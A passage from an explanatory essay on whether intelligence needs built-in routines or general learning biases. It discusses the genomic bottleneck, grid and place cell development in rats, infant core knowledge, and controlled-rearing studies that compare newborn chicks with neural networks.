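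Speed alone is weak evidence, since a colt could have practised some movements in the womb. Zador's example of deer mice is stronger evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The experiment separates inheritance from upbringing, but it doesn't show that the mice inherit a digging procedure. They might inherit a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and learn to dig it, like the hypothetical songbird that can judge a song before it can sing one.

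Zador explains the value of innate abilities by comparing two hypothetical species that perform equally well as adults. One starts at 98% of its adult performance, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species survive that month, so it outcompetes the second. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, especially where surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

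The genome has to carry whatever the animal inherits, and it is far too small to list a human brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so naming all the targets would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

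genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

wiring list: 10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome did nothing else. Zador rounds this up to at least six orders of magnitude. By contrast, the genome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, holds about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 91,000 needed for a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons.

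A mammal's genome must therefore carry rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on what can pass between generations the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that the limit is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are likely to be generic and so to work in new situations. He cites one lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, as a hint that the limit is no accident. This is weak support, because very large genomes consist mostly of repetitive DNA.

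The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring list, but it has plenty of room for built-in routines. A shortest-path planner of 1,000 bytes would take up about one part in 750,000 of its capacity. Instructions for growing a planner out of neurons would probably be longer, but the genome could still hold many such routines. Its small size is therefore weaker evidence for general biases over routines than it first seems.

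### Networks grown from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and a colleague tested whether a useful network can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small "genome" network to produce the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights.

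Training alternates between the two networks. The large network practises its task for a while, and the genome network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights. Because it is too small to memorise them, it produces an approximation, which becomes the large network's starting point in the next round. In the simplest task, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this 500 times. The aim is to find the genome G that minimises

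J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, they fixed the size and reduced the error.

The table shows how well the large networks classified images at the start of their "lives". Random guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
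|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights in the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so its skill depended on how the genome network had arranged the weights. Networks playing the video game BeamRider kept nearly all their skill at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

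A network that correctly identifies 94% of digits before any training has a built-in routine by this debate's working test. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a genomic bottleneck should favour reusable modules over circuits hard-coded for one task. The experiments show that it can also transmit skill at one task very well, at least when the genome is selected for that task.

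The inherited skill did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, they started with a higher score but then improved along the same curve as a network that started with random weights. Inheriting weights from a different task had mixed effects. A network with weights inherited from the digit task learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits.

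Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better, and Shuvaev and colleagues traced the benefit to particular layers. Networks that inherited only the first layer through the bottleneck reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for networks that received an uncompressed copy of that layer. Inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning. Early layers of image networks usually detect simple features such as edges, while the last ones are closer to the categories of the original task. Compression thus helped when the inherited structure was general, while structure specific to the original task hindered learning on the new one.

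Compression also discouraged strange solutions. A simulated cheetah trained from random weights often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back. Cheetahs that started from a genome ran conventionally. They also adapted faster than cheetahs with a full copy of uncompressed weights when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. But the main results on this task used only 4.9-fold compression.

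These ratios are all far below the 600,000 the human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress further, but they have not shown this at brain scale. Their method also lets a network's lifetime learning alter the genome directly, which biological evolution cannot do. The later *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that recurrent networks wired this way were easier to compress and more robust to disturbance than directly trained ones, although it tested them on only two small tasks.

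### How rats come to know where they are

Recordings from young rats show more directly what a brain has in place before it navigates. They cover grid cells, head-direction cells (which signal which way the animal is facing) and place cells (which signal where it is).

Two groups recorded these cells as pups left the nest for the first time, at a little over two weeks old. *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats* (Wills, Cacucci and colleagues, 2010) reports adult-like directional firing from the start. Place cells were also active but became more stable and precise as the rats grew up. Stable grid cells appeared later and then matured quickly. Rosamund Langston and colleagues found a rudimentary map of space in pups of the same age. Discover's *Yes We Kant* cites the independent groups' agreement as good evidence that the findings are reliable.

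Later recordings gave a more exact timetable. Head-direction cells are adult-like by 15 or 16 days of age, according to the review *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*. *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* reports that a few grid cells appear at 20 or 21 days and that their numbers are nearly adult a day or two later. Until then, place cells are most accurate near walls, and afterwards they are about equally accurate everywhere. Even before weaning, when grid cells are still immature, place cells switch to a new map in a new environment as an adult's do, according to *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*.

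A fixed order of development does not prove that a genetic programme is at work, because learning can produce the same order. Abrate's *From movement to cognitive maps* describes a network that received a panoramic view and signals about its own speed and turning, and had to predict the next view. Units that signalled direction appeared before units that signalled place, although the network was given no information about position. The researchers supplied the grid-like input, so the experiment does not explain where grid cells come from.

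*Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, a 2026 preprint by Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that some spatial structure comes before experience of space. When an animal turns through a full circle, its head-direction cells return to the activity they began with, so their possible patterns form a ring. The activity of a group of grid cells repeats in two directions across the floor, so its possible patterns form the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The researchers found rings in the joint activity of many neurons in pups nine days old, and tori at ten days, before the pups could see, hear, walk on four legs or explore. The patterns gradually lined up with landmarks once the pups began exploring at 15 or 16 days, and produced stable grids by three weeks.

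The pups seem to have had a coordinate system before they had any places to map. This resembles the robot's empty map module, though much more of the internal machinery was already running. The system does not plan, and the pup cannot use it to locate itself until something ties the coordinates to the world. A ten-day-old pup has already felt its own movements, so some early learning could have helped form the patterns. Still, the finding helps explain why most artificial networks learn to track position without developing grids, since the pattern in rats may come from the brain's wiring rather than from the task.

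### Rats raised in spheres

To find out what experience adds, Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, raised rats for two to three months in opaque spheres, which lack the flat floors, straight walls and corners of ordinary cages. They raised other rats in opaque cubes or large cages full of objects. They then let each rat explore a square box 1.5 metres wide and counted how many of the recorded neurons met a strict test for grid cells.

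| Home | Day 1 | Days 1 to 3 together | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 of 31 | 3 of 84 (4%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Cube | 4 of 27 | 20 of 113 (18%) | Not tested |
| Cage with objects | 8 of 53 | 28 of 123 (23%) | Not tested |

The totals for three days may count some neurons more than once, so the samples may be smaller than they look. The difference is still large, but it disappeared after a week in the box. Sphere-raised rats had normal head-direction cells from the first day. Four rats that moved into a sphere only as adults and lived there for over ten weeks had normal numbers of grid cells afterwards. Early experience of walls and corners therefore seems to help rats use grids sooner in a new place, but does not seem necessary for grids to form. The researchers suggest that the sphere-raised rats may have had grids all along and needed a few days to anchor them to an unfamiliar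 shape.

Place cells gave a similar result. Farooq and Dragoi (2024), in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, raised rats in spheres until they were 24 days old and then put them on a straight track for the first time. The researchers could estimate each rat's position from the activity of its place cells to within about 5 centimetres, as accurately as for rats from ordinary cages. While the rats slept before the run, their place cells fired in some sequences that matched the order in which they later fired along the track, so part of the code for a straight path existed before the rats had seen one.

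However, individual place cells in the rats raised in spheres responded to longer stretches of track, and the two ends of the track activated more similar groups of cells. Four days on several tracks largely reversed these effects.

Both experiments removed a particular kind of geometry but left other experience of space. Rats in a sphere still walk, turn, feel gravity and meet their littermates in different places. The results show that a rat's brain can develop a spatial code without straight lines and corners, but not how it would develop without any movement through space.

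### Instinct as a source of lessons

An inborn behaviour can also help an animal learn by giving it the right experience. In *Instinct and learning*, Shamash (2020) describes his group's experiments on mice that had to reach a shelter or food on the far side of an obstacle. The mice could take efficient routes within 20 minutes in a new arena. They innately tended to run towards the obstacle's edges, and they learned to divide a route into two stages, first to the edge and then to the goal, only after such a run. Merely seeing the obstacle did not help them.

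A follow-up experiment showed that the runs caused the learning. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (2023), Shamash and colleagues used brain stimulation to interrupt mice whenever they ran towards an obstacle's edge. The mice then failed to learn the two-stage route, while interrupting other movements did not prevent the learning.

The edge-running comes before learning, so it is closer to a routine than to a bias such as locality. It makes the mouse collect experience from which it can quickly learn routes to shelter, but it does not contain any of those routes. Frontier exploration similarly sends a classical robot to places missing from its map. A designer could build in such a habit and leave planning to a learner. This would give the learner better data with very little built-in machinery, and it might be a simpler way to reduce the experience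 the learner needs than building in a complete planner.

### What infants seem to expect

Researchers can't control everything human infants see from birth, so most evidence for core knowledge in humans comes from where infants look and search. *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, by Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke (1983), reports one of the best-known experiments. Four-month-old infants watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants usually look longer at what is new to them, and these infants looked longer at the two short rods, so they had apparently perceived a single rod behind the block. Infants showed no such preference when the partly hidden rod stayed still, so they seemed to rely on the parts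 moving together to tell that they belonged to one object.

In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a similar test and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen only the two visible ends. Infants might therefore learn in their first months to perceive a whole object behind a block. But in 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues tested newborns with a jumping motion, which newborns may find easier to see, and got the same result as with older infants. So immature vision could explain the earlier failure.

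In *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children* (1994), Linda Hermer and Spelke tested how young children find their bearings. They hid a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room while a child of about 18 to 24 months watched. They then covered the child's eyes, turned the child around until the child was disoriented, and let the child search. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape, for example a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. The children searched mostly in the correct corner and the one opposite it, and about equally in each, even when a blue wall distinguished the two. Hermer and Spelke concluded that children find their bearings with a separate system that uses the shape of the room and ignores colour. Amy Learmonth and colleagues later found that toddlers did use such landmarks in a larger room, which is hard to reconcile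 with a system that always ignores them.

Byrnes suggests asking three questions about any skill that appears inborn. The first is whether the behaviour is real. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. The second is whether the infant has already learned the skill. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and at that rate an 18-month-old has been awake for 24 million. The third is which part of the brain produces the behaviour.

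Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph take up that last question in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023). They argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. In the meantime, the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, produces much of what infants do. They think developmental psychologists have often attributed such behaviour to the cortex and then treated it as an early form of adult thought.

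This criticism weakens the claim that infant core knowledge grows directly into adult concepts. It does not show that infants lack the expectations, and a routine in the brainstem would be just as innate as one in the cortex. The criticism is also weaker for toddlers who walk and search, but they have had far more time to learn. Testing younger infants reduces the role of learning but makes it more likely that the brainstem is responsible. To exclude learning, researchers would have to control everything an infant sees from birth, which they can do with chicks but not with children.

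### Many modules or one learner

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are associated with evolved modularity, a form of massive modularity in which the modules are inherited programs for problems such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argues nearly the opposite, that all significant mental procedures are learned. In his view, the brain starts with machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

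Cannell's best evidence comes from a study published in 2000, in which researchers redirected nerve signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Neurons there came to respond to the orientation of lines, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see. He also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. They process the echoes largely in cortex that normally handles vision.

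These cases show that what a piece of cortex does depends heavily on its input, but not that cortex can learn any task. Cannell acknowledges that the rewired cortex did not process vision quite as well as normal visual cortex, though he thinks the surgery might be the cause. Vision and hearing also both require finding patterns in neighbouring signals, so a cortex with a built-in preference for local patterns could handle either and still be badly suited to a task without such patterns.

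He also concedes that nearly everyone's cortex has the same specialised areas in the same places, which appears to support modularity. He attributes this to similar wiring, which gives each area similar input from person to person and so leads to similar learning. That is plausible, but it makes the two views hard to distinguish by looking at adult brains. He also argues that a brain's failure to learn something does not count against his view, because the brain may have lacked time or capacity. The logic is fair, but it makes his hypothesis hard to falsify.

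Cannell and Zador both rely on cortical uniformity, the idea that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. Cannell takes this as evidence that one learning method acquires many skills. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring and infers that evolution found a circuit generic enough to reuse. These views are compatible, because a circuit that evolution supplied and that learns whatever its input contains is both innate and a general bias.

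### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes proposes that some parts of the brain learn from scratch and others have built-in routines. The parts that learn from scratch are the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head). He defines the cortex and striatum broadly, to include the hippocampus and parts of the amygdala. According to the figures he cites, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%, and he puts the total share that learns from scratch at over 90%. In his account, the built-in routines are in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates drives such as hunger, and they work from birth.

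On this hypothesis, inborn behaviour comes from the small part of the brain that does not learn from scratch. Mice have a fully built-in routine for escaping birds, in which a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. The brainstem can also adjust its routines. Its superior colliculus keeps maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, so that an animal looks straight at the source of a noise, and can correct the alignment when the animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this may take as few as eight adjustable quantities, far fewer than a system that learns from scratch would need.

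Byrnes supports his view with the findings of Blumberg and Adolph, which place newborn behaviour outside the cortex. He also points to the uniformity of the cortex. If every area runs a similar algorithm but adults use different areas for vision, planning and language, learning is the obvious source of the differences. He adds that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into simpler cortex with three layers. One learning algorithm can work at many settings, but it is hard to imagine a smooth series of useful steps between two unrelated programs.

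Byrnes's most specific argument concerns pattern separation, in which a very large number of small neurons, called granule cells, each combine a few incoming signals. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks the exact combinations are random on a small scale. If so, the meaning of the signals they send to other cells isn't fixed in advance, and the circuit has to learn before it can do anything useful. The genome's 6 billion bits come to about an eighth of a bit per granule cell, which is too little to list the cells' connections.

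That calculation does not prove randomness, because Shuvaev and colleagues showed in experiments that short rules can produce intricate and useful wiring. Byrnes has better evidence from fruit flies, since genetically identical flies share a similar structure but differ in their connections. He is not sure the same is true of vertebrates.

The hypothesis has other weak points, several of which he admits. Researchers disagree about cortical uniformity, and he finds studies of newborns hard to judge. Most of his confidence comes from having used the hypothesis to explain many facts about the brain without getting stuck. This is some evidence, but he is judging his own explanations, and a flexible enough theory can fit many facts. He names Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject the hypothesis. He also criticises Zador for discussing innateness as though the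 whole brain were alike. That criticism seems right, because Zador's examples of inborn behaviour do not show that the cortex produces it.

The recordings by Guardamagna and colleagues are a harder test of Byrnes's hypothesis, because grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which the hypothesis covers. His definition of learning from scratch allows elaborate innate wiring, so an organised pattern at ten days does not refute him. It would refute him if it guided useful behaviour before the pup had learned to use it, which the recordings do not show. They do show that "random at first", his comparison with untrained networks, poorly describes at least one part of the cortex.

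The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how much is innate. Learned memories may need a lot of tissue, while a routine for fleeing from birds needs very little. A brain could learn from scratch in 90% of its volume and still depend on hundreds of inherited routines in the rest.

### What a brain can show about machines

Brains show that learning and built-in routines can work together in a general intelligence. They do not show that every general intelligence needs both, because nobody has observed a human mind develop without a brainstem, and an infant without one could not survive for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as being unable to breathe. Brains also do not show that learning alone is enough. The cortex may well learn from scratch, but it always does so with a brainstem that keeps the infant alive, directs its gaze and supplies some of its rewards.

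Byrnes notes that some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, and that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. These cases are rough natural ablations. They suggest that parts every healthy brain has may be useful but not necessary for general intelligence.

Zador disagrees that a machine could take a very different route. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that a machine will need the brain's design principles to match them. His example is an aeroplane, which flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into water and catch a fish. The argument is most convincing for bodily skills, which he considers the hard part of intelligence. It has become less convincing for abstract skills since 2019, because language models have learned to reason about objects and space with no known built-in system for either.

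Evolution also worked under limits that designers do not share. A newborn animal has to survive its first day, and it can inherit only what its genome can encode. Engineers can train one machine in safety and copy all of its weights into the next. In his talk slides, *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador says human culture gets around the genome's limited capacity by passing on knowledge through speech and writing. Copying weights goes further, because the new machine has the knowledge without having to learn it.

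A robot with weights copied from one that had learned to walk could walk on its first day, as a colt does, even if nobody had written a walking routine. But the first robot still has to learn by practising. If falls would badly damage it and no simulator is accurate enough to practise in, it makes sense to build in some ability to walk, for the same reason that colts evolved it.

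## Machines and newborns trained on the same experience

An animal and a machine may behave differently because they started with different equipment or because they had different experience. Most comparisons, such as the one between people and networks on Frostbite, let both vary. To isolate the effect of the starting equipment, researchers have to give both learners the same experience.

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University trains newborn chicks and neural networks on the same experience. Chicks suit this purpose better than human infants. The review *Origins of Knowledge* notes that infants may already have learned a skill by the time researchers find it. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent, so an experimenter can choose every object it sees from hatching and test the chick within days.

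### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers call this method controlled rearing. Wood's chicks hatch in darkness and live alone in chambers with display screens on two opposite walls. Even the food is loose grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and so does not behave like an object.

The tests rely on imprinting. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees, normally its mother, and tries to stay close to it. Once a chick has imprinted on a virtual object, the experimenter can show the chick two objects and see which one it approaches.

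In an experiment Wood published in 2013, 35 chicks each spent their first week with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick's chamber showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour on the other. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the range in which the chick had seen its own, so on most trials the wrong object matched what the chick remembered more closely, pixel by pixel. The chicks still scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Recognising an object from new angles is called view-invariant recognition.

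### Networks in the same chamber

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine to give networks the same experience as the chicks. A simulated agent moved through it at random while its camera recorded 10,000 small images for each of the four rearing conditions. Convolutional networks then trained on these images without labels.

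Later networks used time as their teacher. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and training makes the lists for successive images more alike than the lists for images from other moments. For the image at time t, the error is

loss = −log [ (exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum covers every other image in the batch. Suppose the batch contains the two following images and ten others. If all of them are equally similar to the first, the fraction is 2/12 and the loss is about 1.8. If the two following images have a similarity of 1 to the first and the rest have 0, the loss falls to about 0.5. The rule builds in locality in time, the assumption that whatever the camera records within 0.3 seconds is probably the same thing, but nothing specific to objects.

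Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared many such networks with the 35 chicks. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the network's output. They trained the classifier on labelled images from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. The first two networks in the table learned from single images and altered copies of them, and the third learned from images that appeared close together in time.

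| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |

Transformers also succeeded, although they do not start with convolution's assumptions about space. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that transformers of every size did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest did worse than the others. Convolutional networks with the same time-based objective outperformed the transformers by 7.3%, which fits the evidence that assuming locality reduces the data a network needs. The 2024 paper adds that networks with time-based objectives tended to do well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

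The researchers conclude that a generic learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or space can learn view-invariant recognition from what a chick sees. That conclusion calls for caution because, in the table, the 34-layer network scored 76% before any training, more than the chicks' 69% on new views. The untrained network had learned nothing from the chamber, which means much of the score must come from convolution and the classifier. The classifier also had labelled pictures of both objects, while a chick had seen only one, without labels.

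Pandey and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in the 2024 study. In one version, the classifier learned from a single range of viewpoints, and the networks still beat chance. In another, they used no labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the one familiar object from the network's output, then checked whether it reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one. It did for the convolutional network and for three of the four transformers, but the effect was small. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported statistics for the convolutional network imply that a random image of the familiar object would have a lower error than one of the unfamiliar object only about 57% of the time. The chicks saw many images in each trial, so this percentage is not directly comparable with theirs, but "chick-level" performance depends a good deal on how researchers test the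 network.

In another experiment, they trained the same kinds of network on head-camera video of adults going about ordinary activities. These networks were about as good overall at telling the chicks' two objects apart as the ones trained on views from the chamber. The networks therefore seem to have learned general features of three-dimensional scenes, which either environment could provide, more than anything about the particular object.

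Networks may also get more practice than the animal. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from about ten images a second, so a chick that sleeps half the time takes in roughly 3 million images in its first week. The largest training sets had 80,000 images, equivalent to about four hours of a chick's life. But the transformers of 2023 were trained on each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's total. This weakens the claim that networks are as efficient as chicks, but not the claim that the chamber contains enough information to learn from.

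### Machines that have to act

The networks described so far received images in a fixed order, whereas a chick decides where to go and what to look at. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used networks to control simulated bodies. Each of 312 machines spent a million steps in the virtual chamber, where it could move forward, move back or turn. The machines were trained by reinforcement learning, and each machine's rewards came only from one of three built-in forms of curiosity. They then took the same test as the chicks.

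| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent near the familiar object instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals with view-invariant recognition | 87% | 5% |

The last figure, 5%, is barely above chance if the machines had to pass the same statistical test as the chicks. A subject choosing at random would pass that test, in the right direction, two or three times in a hundred.

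The gap does not show that the machines lacked innate knowledge of objects. Their visual networks had only two convolutional layers, and similar but larger networks can learn suitable features from the same chamber. Their rewards were also wrong for the task, because all three kinds of curiosity favored novelty, while an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar. Some machines probably stayed near the object only because a moving object is less predictable than a blank wall.

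The chicks have an inborn drive to approach an object and stay near it, which gives their visual learning a purpose. This drive resembles the standard by which Byrnes's hypothetical bird judges a song, because it makes every chick learn a similar behaviour without specifying which object to follow. The machines, by contrast, differed greatly from one another despite having the same design and environment. A fairer test would reward them for staying near the first object they see, then check whether they recognise objects as well as the chicks do.

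### Object permanence against the evidence

Object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when hidden, is part of core knowledge and of McCarthy's list for a robot child. Recognising an object does not require it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues tested whether chicks have this expectation without having seen anything hidden.

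In the first experiment, eight chicks each spent four days with one virtual object in an otherwise empty room, so they never saw one object pass behind another. From the fifth day, a test began whenever the chick approached its object. Two screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed hidden for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, one screen slid over the object and moved back to the side with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chose correctly, although they had not seen the object itself move. The preference was weak by the second minute.

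In the second experiment, eight other chicks saw an object disappear behind one of two screens thousands of times. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the same screen, while for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. Both patterns were equally predictable. During the tests the screens stayed up, so the chicks got no information about where the object was after it disappeared. All eight went mainly to the screen where it had disappeared, whichever pattern they had grown up with.

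A learner that only counted what it saw would have done the opposite in the unnatural world. Suppose it began with a bias towards permanence equivalent to 100 imaginary examples and then saw 3,000 contrary ones. It would give the object a 100/3,100 chance, or about 3%, of being behind the original screen. To keep favouring that screen, it would need a bias equivalent to more than 3,000 examples, which is close to a hard constraint.

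This is the strongest result in the debate for specific innate structure. Most other evidence shows that an animal has a skill early in life but does not rule out that the animal learned it. In this experiment, the chicks were given evidence against the expectation and kept it anyway. The experiment also shows the drawback of a hard constraint, since the chicks searched in a place that was always wrong in the only world they knew.

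The result is limited by its small sample, since only four chicks grew up in the unnatural world. Each of them showed the preference individually, over an average of about 1,660 trials per chick, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another limitation is that the chicks had some experience of persistence that no chamber can prevent, because when a chick looked away from its object and back, the object was usually still there.

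The chicks in the second experiment could also have chosen the original screen by following a simpler rule, which is to go where they last saw the object. A chick could follow this rule without knowing that hidden objects continue to exist. The rule does not explain the harder version of the first experiment, where the screen had moved, but the researchers did not repeat that version in the unnatural world. The chicks may even have learned where the object would reappear and failed to use this knowledge when searching. In each case something specific directs the search, but it could be a built-in search routine rather than a general concept of an object.

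Experience still matters in other ways, so chicks do not hatch with a complete system for seeing. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks had impaired object permanence after growing up with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. Hidden jumps had no such effect. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects.

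### Lessons before hatching

Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks may acquire object permanence before they hatch. Long before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retinas. Each wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Developing brains also strengthen the connection between two neurons when one fires just before the other, so they could learn from the waves that patches of activity move continuously. If a critical period then ended, later evidence might no longer change what they had learned.

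If this is right, the chick's expectation comes from training, so it is not strictly a built-in routine. The genome supplies a source of training data and a general way to learn from it. Marcus's objection to counting evolution as learning does not apply, because the individual animal does the learning. A designer could do something similar by training a network on simple simulated objects before exposing it to the real world, then protecting some of what it has learned. Wood and colleagues propose this kind of "prenatal" training for AI.

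Some later results support part of the idea. In *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves*, Pandey, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on retinal waves, with no built-in assumptions about lines, objects or space. The networks came to respond selectively to edges at particular angles, and waves from different species gave the same result. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) extends the approach to transformers.

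Object permanence requires much more than edge detection, however. A network could learn from the waves that visible things move continuously, but in this account no wave is hidden behind another, so the network would still have to generalize to things it cannot see. Prenatal learning is a plausible explanation, but it will lack direct evidence until a network trained on waves passes the chicks' test in the unnatural world.

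### Video from children's heads

Researchers can record what a child sees with a head-mounted camera and train networks on the video. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake did this in 2024 with about 200 hours from one child, using networks without strong built-in assumptions. On average, their best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. In the same year, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours from one child, together with transcripts of what adults said. It matched a word to the right one of four pictures from the child's own world about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are notable coming from Lake's group because he had argued in 2016 that machines should start with concepts such as objects.

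These results show that some early word learning needs no built-in routines specific to objects. But a child learns to apply a new word to new examples after very few encounters. A few hundred hours is a small sample of childhood, so networks that fall short of this may lack data rather than biases.

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) got much further with 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. Their transformer receives one frame and a random tenth of the patches of a second frame, taken up to 0.45 seconds later, and must predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network has to use the few patches from the second to infer how they moved. After training, it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and it separated objects from their surroundings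 about as well as several systems trained on human labels. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

Aw and colleagues also tested predictions about a hand moving one or two objects, for example whether an object falls along with its support. The network got nearly everything right. So did V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, when trained on its usual large collection of videos, but not when trained only on the children's videos. The design of the learner therefore made a large difference when the experience was the same, although neither design included knowledge of objects in its network. Aw and colleagues caution that V-JEPA 2 was not built to answer such questions without further training.

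The network learned from video how things move, but the researchers decided that parts that move together count as one object, and they built that rule into their queries. To find an object, they shift one small patch in the image and see which other parts the network predicts will move with it. This works because objects tend to move as connected wholes, which is one of the principles of core knowledge.

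The physics test is also lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true next frame than the first frame is, so the network only has to do better than predicting no change. The network is also given the hand's final position. The test does not cover object permanence, because that requires memory over many frames and the network receives only two.

### Surprise at impossible events

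Other tests adapt the method psychologists use with infants. Researchers show a network pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The network's "surprise" is the size of the difference between what it predicted for a given moment and what the video showed. The network passes a trial if the impossible video produces more surprise than the possible one.

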